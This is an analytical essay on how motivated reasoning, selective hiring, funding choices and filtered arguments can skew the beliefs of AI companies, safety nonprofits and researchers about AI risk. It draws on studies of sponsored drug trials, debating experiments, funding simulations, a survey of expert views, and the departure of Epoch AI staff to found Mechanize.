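Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, so medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. A 2012 review by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. The 2017 update, by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured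 the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly with others.

Nobody assigned sponsors to these trials at random. A company may sensibly pay for trials of the drugs it expects to work, and it can also choose a weak treatment to compare them with, so the figures are weak evidence of what the researchers believed. The 2012 review found no difference between the two groups in other markers of quality, such as the risk of bias. A reader could therefore check each study for errors, find few, and still come away with too favourable a view of the drugs. Someone who reads only the evaluations that AI companies choose to fund, or only the failures that campaigners choose to publicize, could be misled in the same way.

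### How small biases multiply

Suppose an analyst at a campaign group wants to know whether a new safety technique will work on more powerful models. She looks first for ways it could fail, because that is her job. Similarly, the debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the gap in beliefs about facts and 44% of the gap in confidence.

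Someone who argues that AI is dangerous is likely to test a reassuring result harder than an alarming one. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) asked people to rate political arguments objectively. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly looking for faults. People can even reason better about claims they don't want to believe. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test a rule. When the rule implied that they might die early, about half looked for the evidence that could refute it, compared with about 15% otherwise.

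Finally, she has to decide when to stop checking. If her estimate is surprisingly low, she goes back over the calculation and finds a mistake, but if it is about what she expected, she moves on to the next question. Each correction improves the estimate, but the mistakes that favour her view remain because she never looks for them.

These habits can matter even if each has a small effect. Suppose that a catastrophe requires six steps, and that an even-handed analyst would give each a 50% chance if the previous ones had happened. The overall risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose that a worried analyst's habits in choosing what to read, testing it, and deciding when to stop each multiply the odds of every step by 1.1. Together they raise the odds of each step by a third, from even to 1.33 to 1, or a 57% chance. A hopeful analyst with equally strong habits in the other direction gives each step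 43%.

| | Hopeful analyst | Even-handed analyst | Worried analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each step | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Probability of all six | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The worried analyst's final estimate is 5.6 times the hopeful one's. Random errors would partly cancel over six steps, but errors in the same direction compound. Real biases are less consistent. In the debates, the bias on facts was absent on some motions and more than three times the average on one about private military companies.

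The structure of an estimate can matter more than these biases. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 98.4%. The same biases move it only between 96.5% and 99.4%. Published estimates differ in structure in this way. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps that would all have to occur for a catastrophe and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. The same year the AI researcher Nate Soares listed conditions that would all have to hold for things to go well, and put the risk above 90%. Both structures are reasonable, so people can settle on the one that suits them without making a mistake that a critic could point to.

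In 2026, a former neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment tried to estimate the combined effect of such biases on beliefs about AI. The researcher multiplied together four biases, in how people frame questions and how they select, evaluate and remember evidence, then counted all four again for the people they trust. A belief that deserved 50% confidence rose to 69% for a careful scientist and 86% for a typical thinker. The researcher stressed that many of the inputs were guesses, and the 86% looks too high. It depends mostly on two factors of about 2 for selecting evidence, one of them based on the finding that people choose articles they agree with nearly twice as often as ones they disagree with. But reading twice as many articles on one side doesn't double the odds that it is right, especially if the articles repeat one another. Without those two factors, the combined bias before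 adjusting for overlap falls from a factor of 9 to a factor of 2.4.

### Rational disagreement about the same evidence

People can also judge the same evidence differently without wanting any particular answer. Suppose a new study reports that an AI safeguard failed. Half of such studies are sound and report the truth, while the others are flawed and report a failure half the time, whatever the truth is. A reader who already gave the safeguard an 80% chance of failing should put the chance that the study is sound at 62%, while a reader who gave it a 20% chance of failing should say 29%. Both have applied the rules of probability correctly, though the second may seem to be dismissing unwelcome research. Both also raise their estimates of the chance that the safeguard fails, the first from 80% to 92% and the second from 20% to 43%.

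Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the usual experiments on political bias often can't distinguish motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs, because supporters of different parties differ in both what they want to be true and what they already believe. Earlier bias may have shaped those prior beliefs, but the way people read one report can't show whether it did.

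Random assignment answers most of this objection, because on average it gives both sides the same starting beliefs. The experiments with debaters, litigants and forensic experts used it, but the comparisons of sponsored drug trials and of lawyers' predictions about their own cases did not. Schwardmann and colleagues also discuss Tappin and colleagues' point that people may take a request to defend a view as a hint that the view has merit. Everyone at a debating tournament knows that sides are assigned at random, so the assignment gives no such hint. This is less clear for Moore's advisers, who had read their client's own valuation before giving theirs and could reasonably have treated it as evidence, although the difference between the two sides remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

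Even these experiments don't prove that wishes distort belief. A debater who has spent fifteen minutes collecting arguments for one side may forget to allow for their being one-sided. Schwardmann and colleagues couldn't tell whether their debaters failed to make this correction or preferred not to. Some economists have tested wishful thinking more directly, by giving people good and bad news and checking whether they respond more to the good. Several found no difference, and people generally responded too little to both. Celniker and Ditto (2024) provide stronger evidence that wishes affect judgment. They measured prior beliefs separately from preferences and found that each affected how people rated the methods of a scientific study.

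The distinction matters to an organization mainly because it affects the remedy. If wishful thinking were the main cause, larger rewards for accuracy should help, but a tenfold increase made no clear difference to the debaters. The litigants did benefit from having to look for weaknesses in their own case. Together these results suggest that one-sided searching is the larger cause, although they come from different experiments.

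### Which way the motives pull on AI

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its members fund and staff much of AI safety research. In a prominent criticism, one member accused the movement of motivated reasoning, observing that its charities rarely, if ever, find their own work to be harmful when they estimate its cost-effectiveness. Another member added that people who care about the very long run can justify almost any project by saying it might slightly improve humanity's chances.

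Other members offered counterexamples. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, reported that proposals to reduce AI risk usually looked almost as likely to do harm as good. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, had abandoned large parts of its early curriculum after seeing little benefit. The critic conceded that the original examples of motivated reasoning were a biased sample, which showed that some existed but not how common it was. A better test would examine a representative sample of the movement's assessments. A year later the critic added that the argument had treated the movement as a single body, when a few people make most of its important decisions.

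A safety nonprofit can exaggerate its value by overstating the danger of AI or by overstating how much its research reduces that danger. The second error could make the world look safer than it is, so proof that these charities overrate themselves wouldn't show that they overestimate AI risk.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether their own motives raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Many are technology enthusiasts who hope AI will cure diseases and postpone death. The former neuroscientist described a strong temptation to overrate the arguments that AI is safe, in order to say "let's build it!", and thought that motives on the whole push harder toward low estimates. On this view, a high estimate from an enthusiast deserves extra weight because it goes against what they want.

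But the same researcher acknowledged that people who have publicly predicted disaster also want to be right and to stay loyal to their friends. The debates give some reason to think that such motives can outlast an older preference. Before each debate, debaters leaned 4.6 points toward the facts that suited their politics. An hour later that lean had fallen to 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero, while most of the gap between the assigned sides remained. An enthusiast who takes a job warning about AI might change in the same way, as might a worried researcher who joins a company to make its models safer and then has to defend releasing them.

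Nobody has measured which motive is stronger among people who work on AI, but a campaign group and an AI company could learn a good deal by asking new employees for the same forecasts before their first day and again a year later. They could also ask people who narrowly missed out on the same jobs, at the same two times. If the employees' views moved toward their employer's position and the others' didn't, the job would be the likely cause. The first forecasts would also show how far apart the two workforces were when they were hired.

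## How hiring and departures skew an organization's beliefs

An AI company and a campaign group would probably disagree about AI risk even if working there had never changed anyone's mind, because different people apply to them, accept their offers and stay. This bias comes from which people work at each organization, so it can exist even when everyone is honest and careful, and checking one person's reasoning won't reveal it.

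### How honest estimates add up to a skewed average

Suppose the true risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and many people estimate it honestly. Their errors are easiest to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.2. If the estimates follow a bell curve around −2.2 with a standard deviation of 1, each standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. About two-thirds of these people then give a figure between 4% and 23%, a modest spread by the standards of the AI debate.

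The average of half a bell curve lies 0.8 standard deviations from its centre. A company whose staff all come from the lower half therefore has average log-odds of −3.0, a risk of about 5%. A campaign group whose staff all come from the upper half averages −1.4, or about 20%. The two risk estimates differ by a factor of four, even though nobody in either organization has reasoned badly and the errors of the whole population cancel out.

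Real filters are less strict than this. If worried people are half as likely as unworried ones to join the company, its average is 8%. Departures can add to the skew. If the more worried half of the company's staff leave over several years and nobody replaces them, the average among those who remain falls from 5% to 3%.

| Who is in the organization | Company | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 10% | 10% |
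| Twice as many from the favoured half as from the other | 8% | 13% |
| Only the favoured half | 5% | 20% |
| Only the favoured half, after its more doubtful half has left | 3% | 28% |

Funding can skew a whole field's published estimates in the same way. Suppose researchers from every part of the curve publish equally often until a sponsor gives those in the lower half enough money to publish three times as much as the others. The average published estimate falls from 10% to 7%. If the sponsor funds the upper half instead, the average rises to 14%.

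An employee whose estimate is 9% is among the most worried people at the company, though slightly less worried than the typical person outside it. If she treats her colleagues as a fair sample of informed opinion, she will conclude that she is overreacting. She could correct for this if she knew how they came to work there. The cut-off in this example is sharp, so the most worried person at the company and the least worried person at the campaign group both say about 10%, which is the right answer. Real cut-offs are less sharp, but an organization can still learn a lot from people at the edge of its range of opinion, including those who turned down a job there or left.

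The example assumes that honest estimates centre on the truth. If everyone started out too worried, the company's filter would, by luck, bring its staff closer to the truth. Selection is a reason to give less weight to an organization's internal consensus, but it doesn't show which organization is wrong.

### Who joins and who leaves an AI company

The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could take a risk that almost all its employees would reject. In its example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and certainly losing a fifth of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because it would lose no more money if the world ended than if it went bankrupt.

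A company's employees might go along with risky work for several reasons. The company may have hired people who honestly but mistakenly think the risk is small, or people too shy to object. It may fire dissenters, so each employee can reason that refusing is pointless because a more compliant replacement would do the work anyway. Or recognizing the danger may require three facts that three separate teams hold and never compare. Nobody has to plan any of this, because competition favours companies whose habits happen to help profits. The essay offers the list as proof that this could happen, without claiming to show how much each mechanism matters.

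An OpenAI employee offered some guesses about how hiring and departures affect beliefs there. The employee called selective hiring "very real" but said much of it came from candidates' own choices, since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Firing seemed to matter little. The employee knew of one person who had arguably lost a job for acting on such beliefs, in complicated circumstances, and thought most of the others who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Compartmentalization didn't seem to matter much either. Teams in a big company don't talk to each other by default, but the employee doubted that this kept many people from worrying.

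The employee also said that safety work gets a large boost if it improves the company's models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product, so people choose those topics. A researcher who wants to study dangers that don't exist yet can stay at the company and keep the same opinions while producing less and less work on those dangers.

By this account, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff did not consider extinction from AI a serious possibility. Another reader found this hard to reconcile with the public warnings of the companies' own leaders and wondered whether a taboo prevented discussion. The employee thought the lack of concern was ordinary, since most Amazon employees probably have no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones, and OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which makes a common outlook hard to maintain. A third reader objected that OpenAI had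 not started out that way, and that a company that drives worried people away filters its staff by belief even if interviewers never ask about risk. Both explanations could be true, and either would make the average opinion at the company weak evidence about the danger. If the employee is right that most staff give the risk little thought, many of them have no considered estimate to report.

This is one person's impression of one company. If it is accurate, changing the interview questions would do little, because the people who would answer them differently never apply. A company could find out where the skew arises by having an outside body collect anonymous forecasts from applicants, new employees and departing employees. If applicants' forecasts already average 5% when those of similar engineers elsewhere average 10%, the gap arises before the interviews. One reader of the essay suggested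 a simpler measure, counting how many employees who voiced a serious disagreement with the company's direction still work there two years later.

Selection can also distort what employees think of their own company. Another participant argued that many employees accept the risks because they expect that if their company failed, its power would pass to someone less responsible. That belief could be reasonable at any one company, but the participant was troubled that people at so many different companies hold it about their own. This pattern could arise even if job-seekers are honest. Suppose three companies are equally responsible, each applicant forms a slightly inaccurate impression of all three, and everyone joins the one that impressed them most. Employees will then overrate their own company, on average by 0.85 times the typical error in a single impression. Even employees who have never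 tried to justify their jobs may therefore be too confident that their lab's presence makes AI safer, a belief on which the lab's case for building AI depends.

### A survey of views by occupation

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared the views of AI safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 responded. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

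| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

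Safety researchers' views differ greatly from those of academics and people in industry, who largely agree with each other. On whether the risks are overstated, the gap between academics and industry is small enough to be due to chance. If academics are the most neutral of the three groups, selection has skewed safety researchers' views much more than industry's. But academics also choose their jobs, so selection may skew their views too. Field's industry group also consisted of machine learning engineers and researchers generally, and frontier labs may differ from other employers.

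The groups were very small. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, and their averages apparently come from just seven people, since all are multiples of one-seventh. The industry averages are consistent with fourteen people. Most of the safety researchers belonged to the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and Field acknowledges that people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

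Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come before the reading. In a small experiment within the survey, respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that avoided the subject of extinction, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years in a field might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that exposure to the arguments explains the difference between the groups.

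### When a funder chooses among honest researchers

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that drug companies once misled a branch of medicine largely by choosing whom to fund. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to judge drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard warned that such drugs could make the problem worse, and spent years testing whether patients on them survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle tested whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. The companies paid for the quick method, which slowly became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

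Morganroth had favoured the quick method before any company paid for it. Winkle also took industry money at first, but when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published many papers, wrote the textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels.

To check that this could happen without corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists who compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. Each scientist uses a slightly different method, which makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. In each round, the scientists run trials of whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally a scientist leaves and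 a newcomer adopts the method of an existing scientist, most often a productive one. A company then pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method makes the drug look at least 3 percentage points better than it is.

The company's payments never affected a scientist's method or reasoning, but they made the simulated community significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger payments did more damage. Adding an independent funder that rewarded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because company money had made many of them productive. An independent funder helped only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

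Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows from the start whose methods favour it. In their own simulation, the company had to learn this by funding researchers and seeing what they reported, and it could still prevent the community from agreeing on the truth. They also doubted that an independent funder could reliably identify industry-funded work. In the simulation, adding a second funder that chose researchers at random limited the damage. They suggested exploring lotteries among proposals that had passed a quality check, but did not simulate the problems lotteries might cause.

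In both models, the company has more influence when the scientists' methods are more varied, because it has more to choose from. A variety of approaches therefore protects a field only if no single funder decides which of them grow.

Funders of AI risk research face similar choices. A company could pay for safety tests that take days and pass over studies that follow a system for a year. A foundation worried about extinction could favour researchers who search for the worst thing a model can be made to do. Both could do this while funding only honest researchers. The simulations show that such selection can bias a field, but their numbers are invented, so they don't show how large the bias would be. Nobody has measured how much it has biased research on AI risk.

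### The case for hiring people who agree

Some organizations deliberately hire for agreement, choosing staff partly because they share the organization's values or its view of AI risk. There are good reasons to do this. A director can leave decisions to colleagues who would decide as she would, without checking each one. A campaign group with a day to respond to a bill has no time to debate whether AI is dangerous. Staff at a safety organization also gain unpublished results, useful contacts and a reputation, and those who share its mission are less likely to use these against it later.

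Organizations often develop uniform beliefs without anyone intending it. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, uses an economic model to show how this happens when managers screen applicants, people sort themselves among employers, and managers direct what their staff learn together. More important employees tend to share the resulting culture more strongly. Among firms whose managers hold firm opinions and whose staff make important decisions, older and more successful firms also tend to have stronger cultures. The people who set an organization's official risk estimate are therefore likely to agree with one another more than its staff as a whole do.

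Van den Steen also shows that a shared culture can survive turnover, so an organization can't count on new hires to correct it. When a successful organization has shared beliefs, the success may have produced the beliefs. A safety nonprofit that grew quickly with a like-minded staff might credit the agreement for its growth when the growth came first.

How much agreement among staff harms an organization depends on what it produces. Staff at a campaign group who support the policy it promotes can do their jobs even if their estimates are all a few points too high. But a forecasting institute exists to produce estimates. If it hires people because they expect AGI soon, its finding that AGI is near mostly reflects its hiring criteria, and anyone who treats the institute as a separate source of evidence counts the same opinion twice.

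### Why an adviser who disagrees may work harder

Disagreement can be useful even when the dissenter has no special knowledge. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who consults an adviser. The two want the same outcome but start with different opinions about the facts. The adviser can look for evidence, but the decision maker can't observe how much effort the adviser puts in. The adviser can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

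Suppose a director thinks 40% of the budget should go to testing AI models. She and her adviser are each uncertain about the best figure, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and both measure a mistake by the square of its distance from that figure. If the adviser also thinks 40% is best, he expects that showing her conclusive evidence would reduce her squared error by 10², or 100 units. If he thinks 45% is best, he expects her to be further off without the evidence, so showing it to her would reduce her squared error by 10² + 5², or 125 units, which gives him 25% more reason to look for it.

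But he also has a reason to hide some of what he finds. Suppose he finds a weak study that points to 38%, and both of them would give it the same weight as their existing opinion. He would then favour 41.5%, but showing the study to the director would move her from 40% to 39%, further from his new estimate, so he does better to say nothing. She can anticipate this, so if he reports nothing after a month's research, she will suspect that he found something like that study and lower her figure anyway. He therefore has a second motive to work hard, which is to avoid having nothing to report.

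Che and Kartik find that the best adviser disagrees slightly with the decision maker. Such an adviser works harder to find persuasive evidence and hides almost none of it, so the decision maker gains more from the extra effort than they lose from what is hidden. The benefit disappears if the decision maker hands the decision to the adviser, who then has no one to persuade. A safety nonprofit could give its most sceptical analyst time to research and a hearing before major decisions, while the director keeps the final say. At least in this model, the analyst would be a poor choice if their view were so far from the director's that neither trusted the other's reading of the evidence.

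In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and inferred editors' politics from whether they contributed more to conservative or liberal topics. Teams with a balance of committed editors from both sides produced higher-quality articles than politically uniform teams. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also held for social issues and science. The mixed teams had longer and more substantive debates on the pages where editors discuss their work, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

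Editors choose which articles to work on, so good articles may attract politically mixed teams rather than result from them. Writing a good encyclopedia article is also different from making an accurate forecast. The finding about policies may be the most useful one for an employer, because the editors disagreed about politics but shared rules about sources and neutrality. Those rules gave them a way to settle arguments that neither side controlled.

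### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in AI and forecasts where they lead. In 2025 three of its staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems. Its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". Epoch publicly wished them well. Many people in effective altruism were angry because they saw Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safe, and Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars. Its former staff were now going to speed AI up, perhaps with skills they had gained there.

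Chris Leong, a member of the movement, argued that organizations working on forecasting and testing should be more careful about whom they hire. He accepted that these organizations benefit from a range of views and that outsiders benefit from sharing information with them. But he said these benefits depend on staff who are less worried about AI risk not using what they learn to profit from the AI boom. Hiring someone gives them power that outlasts the job, so in his view an employer should ask whether it wants that person to have it.

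A critic asked how an institute could make good forecasts about AGI if it hired only people committed to expecting it soon, and said it would "just produce forecasts that re-state the views" it had started with. Leong denied having proposed that. The critic replied that Epoch had to either accept that its staff would have different ideas of what is ethical or hire only people who thought AGI was near and dangerous. Another participant thought this left out many candidates, including people who expect AGI to take decades but consider it very dangerous, and people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and still think that too high to justify hurrying.

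Others defended the founders. Barnett had argued openly for years that the usual case for AI risk was weak, and told Leong that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today without predictably causing greater harm later. One defender doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organization. Another participant suspected that people talked of betrayal mainly because they disliked the founders' position. Breaking a specific promise would be grounds for a fair complaint whichever side the founders were on, but the participant had seen no evidence that they had broken one.

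Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, answered that he had helped start the institute to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said Epoch's staff held a variety of views, which he considered important for working out what will happen, and that its work was useful to people who disagreed with him. His examples were *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read scenarios of very rapid progress that draw on Epoch's data.

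Screening applicants by their risk estimates might not have caught the disagreement. Sevilla put the chance that AI will be bad for humanity overall at 15%, mostly because of concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence, but he still favoured faster development. He wrote that he would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. People who assign the same probability can want opposite policies if they weigh the harm of delay differently. An employer that screens for a high p(doom) narrows the range of forecasts among its staff without ensuring that they agree about what to do.

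Another participant asked whether Epoch should return or redirect unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them, comparing it to a progressive campaign group that turns moderate and keeps spending progressives' money. The comparison is persuasive for a campaign group, whose donors pay for a position. But if a research institute had to return its funding whenever it became less worried, its staff would know that they could lose their jobs for reaching that conclusion. The participant recognized the difference, noting that Epoch's donors had arguably received the research they paid for.

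The dispute also raised the question of whether each organization needs a mix of views or only the field as a whole does. One admirer of Epoch thought that opinions about AGI were suspiciously correlated across the field, as if people had picked them up from one another, and praised the institute for developing a distinct outlook, with slower timelines and more optimism about controlling AI. On this view, a field can stay varied even if each organization is fairly uniform. That works only if people compare the organizations' conclusions, and it still leaves each organization's decisions to people who agree with one another. The simulations of industry funding also suggest that a large funder could let some outlooks grow and others shrink.

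### Hiring for conduct instead of forecasts

As a compromise, Leong suggested in passing that an employer might want to empower someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if that person's views were the opposite of its own. The employer would then hire people who share its standards of conduct and let their forecasts vary. This fits Che and Kartik's model, in which the useful adviser has the same goals as the decision-maker but a different opinion. Wikipedia's rules similarly help editors who disagree work together.

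What counts as responsible depends on the forecast. Leong called Mechanize irresponsible, but if Barnett is right that AI will save many lives at little risk, delaying it is irresponsible. An employer that screens for responsibility without defining it will tend to see it in people who share its forecast. It can avoid this by listing acts that both sides would consider violations. Staff could agree not to use unpublished results for private gain, to disclose investments and job negotiations, to report findings that hurt the organization's case, and to give notice before moving to a company or campaign with a stake in their work.

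Such rules would probably not have prevented Mechanize, because its founders were candid about their opinions and people with their beliefs could honestly have signed every item on the list. The rules would have settled narrower complaints, such as whether the company could use tests that Epoch had developed. An employer who wants to prevent such departures has to forbid staff from ever working to speed up AI. That would again filter out people who expect AI to go well, because they will refuse to sign.

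Such a filter distorts an organization's forecasts more when it excludes more people with low estimates. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the employer accepts anyone who thinks the risk is high enough to justify slowing down. If people think a 2% risk is enough, the employer excludes only about one person in twenty, and the average estimate of the rest is 11% instead of 10%. If people think the risk must be at least 10%, the employer excludes half, and the average is 20%. An organization can therefore ask its staff to support a cautious policy without distorting its forecasts much, provided that people with quite low estimates can also support it. Losing the few who can't may still be serious, because they are likely to know the best arguments that the danger is small.

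Different jobs also call for different hiring tests. A campaign group's spokesperson has to support a pause in public, but the person who estimates the pause's chance of success does not, and may do better work without a commitment to it. A frontier lab can ask its sales staff to believe in the product while recruiting safety testers who doubt it. The testers' doubts will affect the company's beliefs only if their reports reach the people who decide on a release, and if testers who raise doubts aren't sidelined like the worried employees who left OpenAI.

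## How one-sided arguments and deference build false confidence

Colleagues who start with different opinions tend to converge if they all hear the same side. A new researcher at a safety nonprofit reads the papers her colleagues recommend and soon knows ten good arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, whereas at an AI company she might have learned ten good arguments that engineers can keep AI under control. Her colleagues may be honest, but how much the arguments should change her mind depends on how they chose them.

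### What ten arguments are worth

The researcher starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she doubles the odds for each argument, ten arguments multiply them by 1,024 and bring her to 99%.

That would be reasonable if each argument were a separate, unselected piece of evidence, but she has filtered evidence, which people passed on because it favours one side. Suppose a capable advocate would produce ten arguments with probability 0.9 if a catastrophe were coming and 0.8 if it weren't. Hearing ten then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises her estimate from 10% to 11%. By the same reasoning, ten arguments for safety from a company spokesperson should lower a 10% estimate only to 9%, though counting each one as halving the odds would lower it to 0.01%.

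The essay *The Bottom Line* contrasts a "clever arguer", who works for whichever box owner pays more, with a "curious inquirer", who would write down a different probability if the signs were different. It treats the arguer's conclusion as evidence only of who paid. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objected that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how much harder. If the advocate had only a 0.3 chance of finding ten arguments for a false claim, finding them should raise the researcher's estimate to 25%. With the original figures, the advocate would run out of arguments 10% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, so running out should lower the researcher's estimate to about 5%.

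*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, from Read the Sequences, gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What a listener should conclude about the coin depends on how the speaker decided which flips to report, and the same rule applies to evidence in general.

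| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and never mentions tails | 6% |

In the last case, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

This discount applies to the number of arguments. Someone who checks their content can learn much more. If the researcher finds that four of the ten hold up and that each doubles the odds, and an equally hard search for opposing arguments turns up two of the same strength, those two cancel two of the four. The odds then double twice, which raises her probability to 31%. Without the second search, she would have counted only one side's arguments. The essay also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. People who are annoyed by an argument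 usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to imagine that better ones exist.

### Forgetting what nobody mentioned

People often fail to make this correction even when they know exactly how the filter works. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them at least three of the other numbers, including all those on the side of 100 they had guessed.

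Someone who first sees 130 and guesses high might next see 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing ones must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate is 110. Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start, and accurate estimates earned them money. Many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Among those who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or didn't correct at all.

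Reminding participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut their error by about half. Enke concluded that the missing numbers often hadn't come to mind, since people made a similar mistake when the computer hid numbers at random and there was no selection to correct for. Employees of an AI organization have a harder task, because nobody tells them what rule determined which papers and anecdotes reached them.

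### Who has looked for arguments against AI risk?

In 2023 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety argued that this kind of filter had inflated estimates of AI risk. A small and intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that AI was dangerous, and no community had put comparable effort into arguing the opposite. The forecaster estimated the chance of doom at roughly 10% and thought that estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

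Colleagues in the group compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. People who find the case for a religion unconvincing rarely spend their careers refuting it, so full-time defenders far outnumber full-time critics and tend to win the arguments. Likewise, an engineer who finds the case for AI risk absurd goes back to engineering. If asked for reasons, the engineer may give weak ones that the community answered long ago, but might have made a much stronger case after working on it for years.

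The forecaster had also heard worried people say that each newcomer rejects the argument for a different reason, so they have to persuade newcomers one at a time. This pattern can mislead both sides. Suppose ten sceptics each have a separate objection, and each objection still lowers the odds by a fifth after the community has given its best reply. Any one objection takes a person from 50% to 44%, so the sceptic who raised it feels they have lost the argument. Nobody hears all ten objections, which together would take the same person to 10%.

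An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for very high risk estimates, disagreed. The employee replied that arguing a lot for a claim proves nothing either way, because people also argue a lot for claims that are visibly correct. A critic who wants to discount an organization's arguments has to explain why it makes them. MIRI's history didn't fit the obvious explanation. Its founders set out to build advanced AI as quickly as possible and changed their minds after examining their assumption that it would go well. Its first big donor took its staff for technology optimists and stopped supporting it within a few years after deciding that they were too gloomy.

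This is good evidence that money didn't produce MIRI's original conclusion. It is weaker evidence about why the people who joined later hold that view, since many of them came because they already agreed.

The employee thought the most important selection effect favoured low estimates. Machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on extinction risk, are trusted by outsiders as the experts, and have financial and social reasons to argue that their work is safe. The employee also thought one-sided effort matters less as a debate gets older. Even if ten times as many people look for reasons to worry as for reasons to relax, the thousandth argument adds less than the tenth, and a reader can find the main points on both sides with a little more searching.

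But the employee conceded that the search for counterarguments had been shallower, the kind people do to win a casual conversation. So much of the forecaster's complaint still holds. Searching can't turn up arguments that nobody has worked out yet, and neither the employee nor the forecaster could show how strong those arguments would be. One way to find out would be to pay able sceptics to develop their case for a year.

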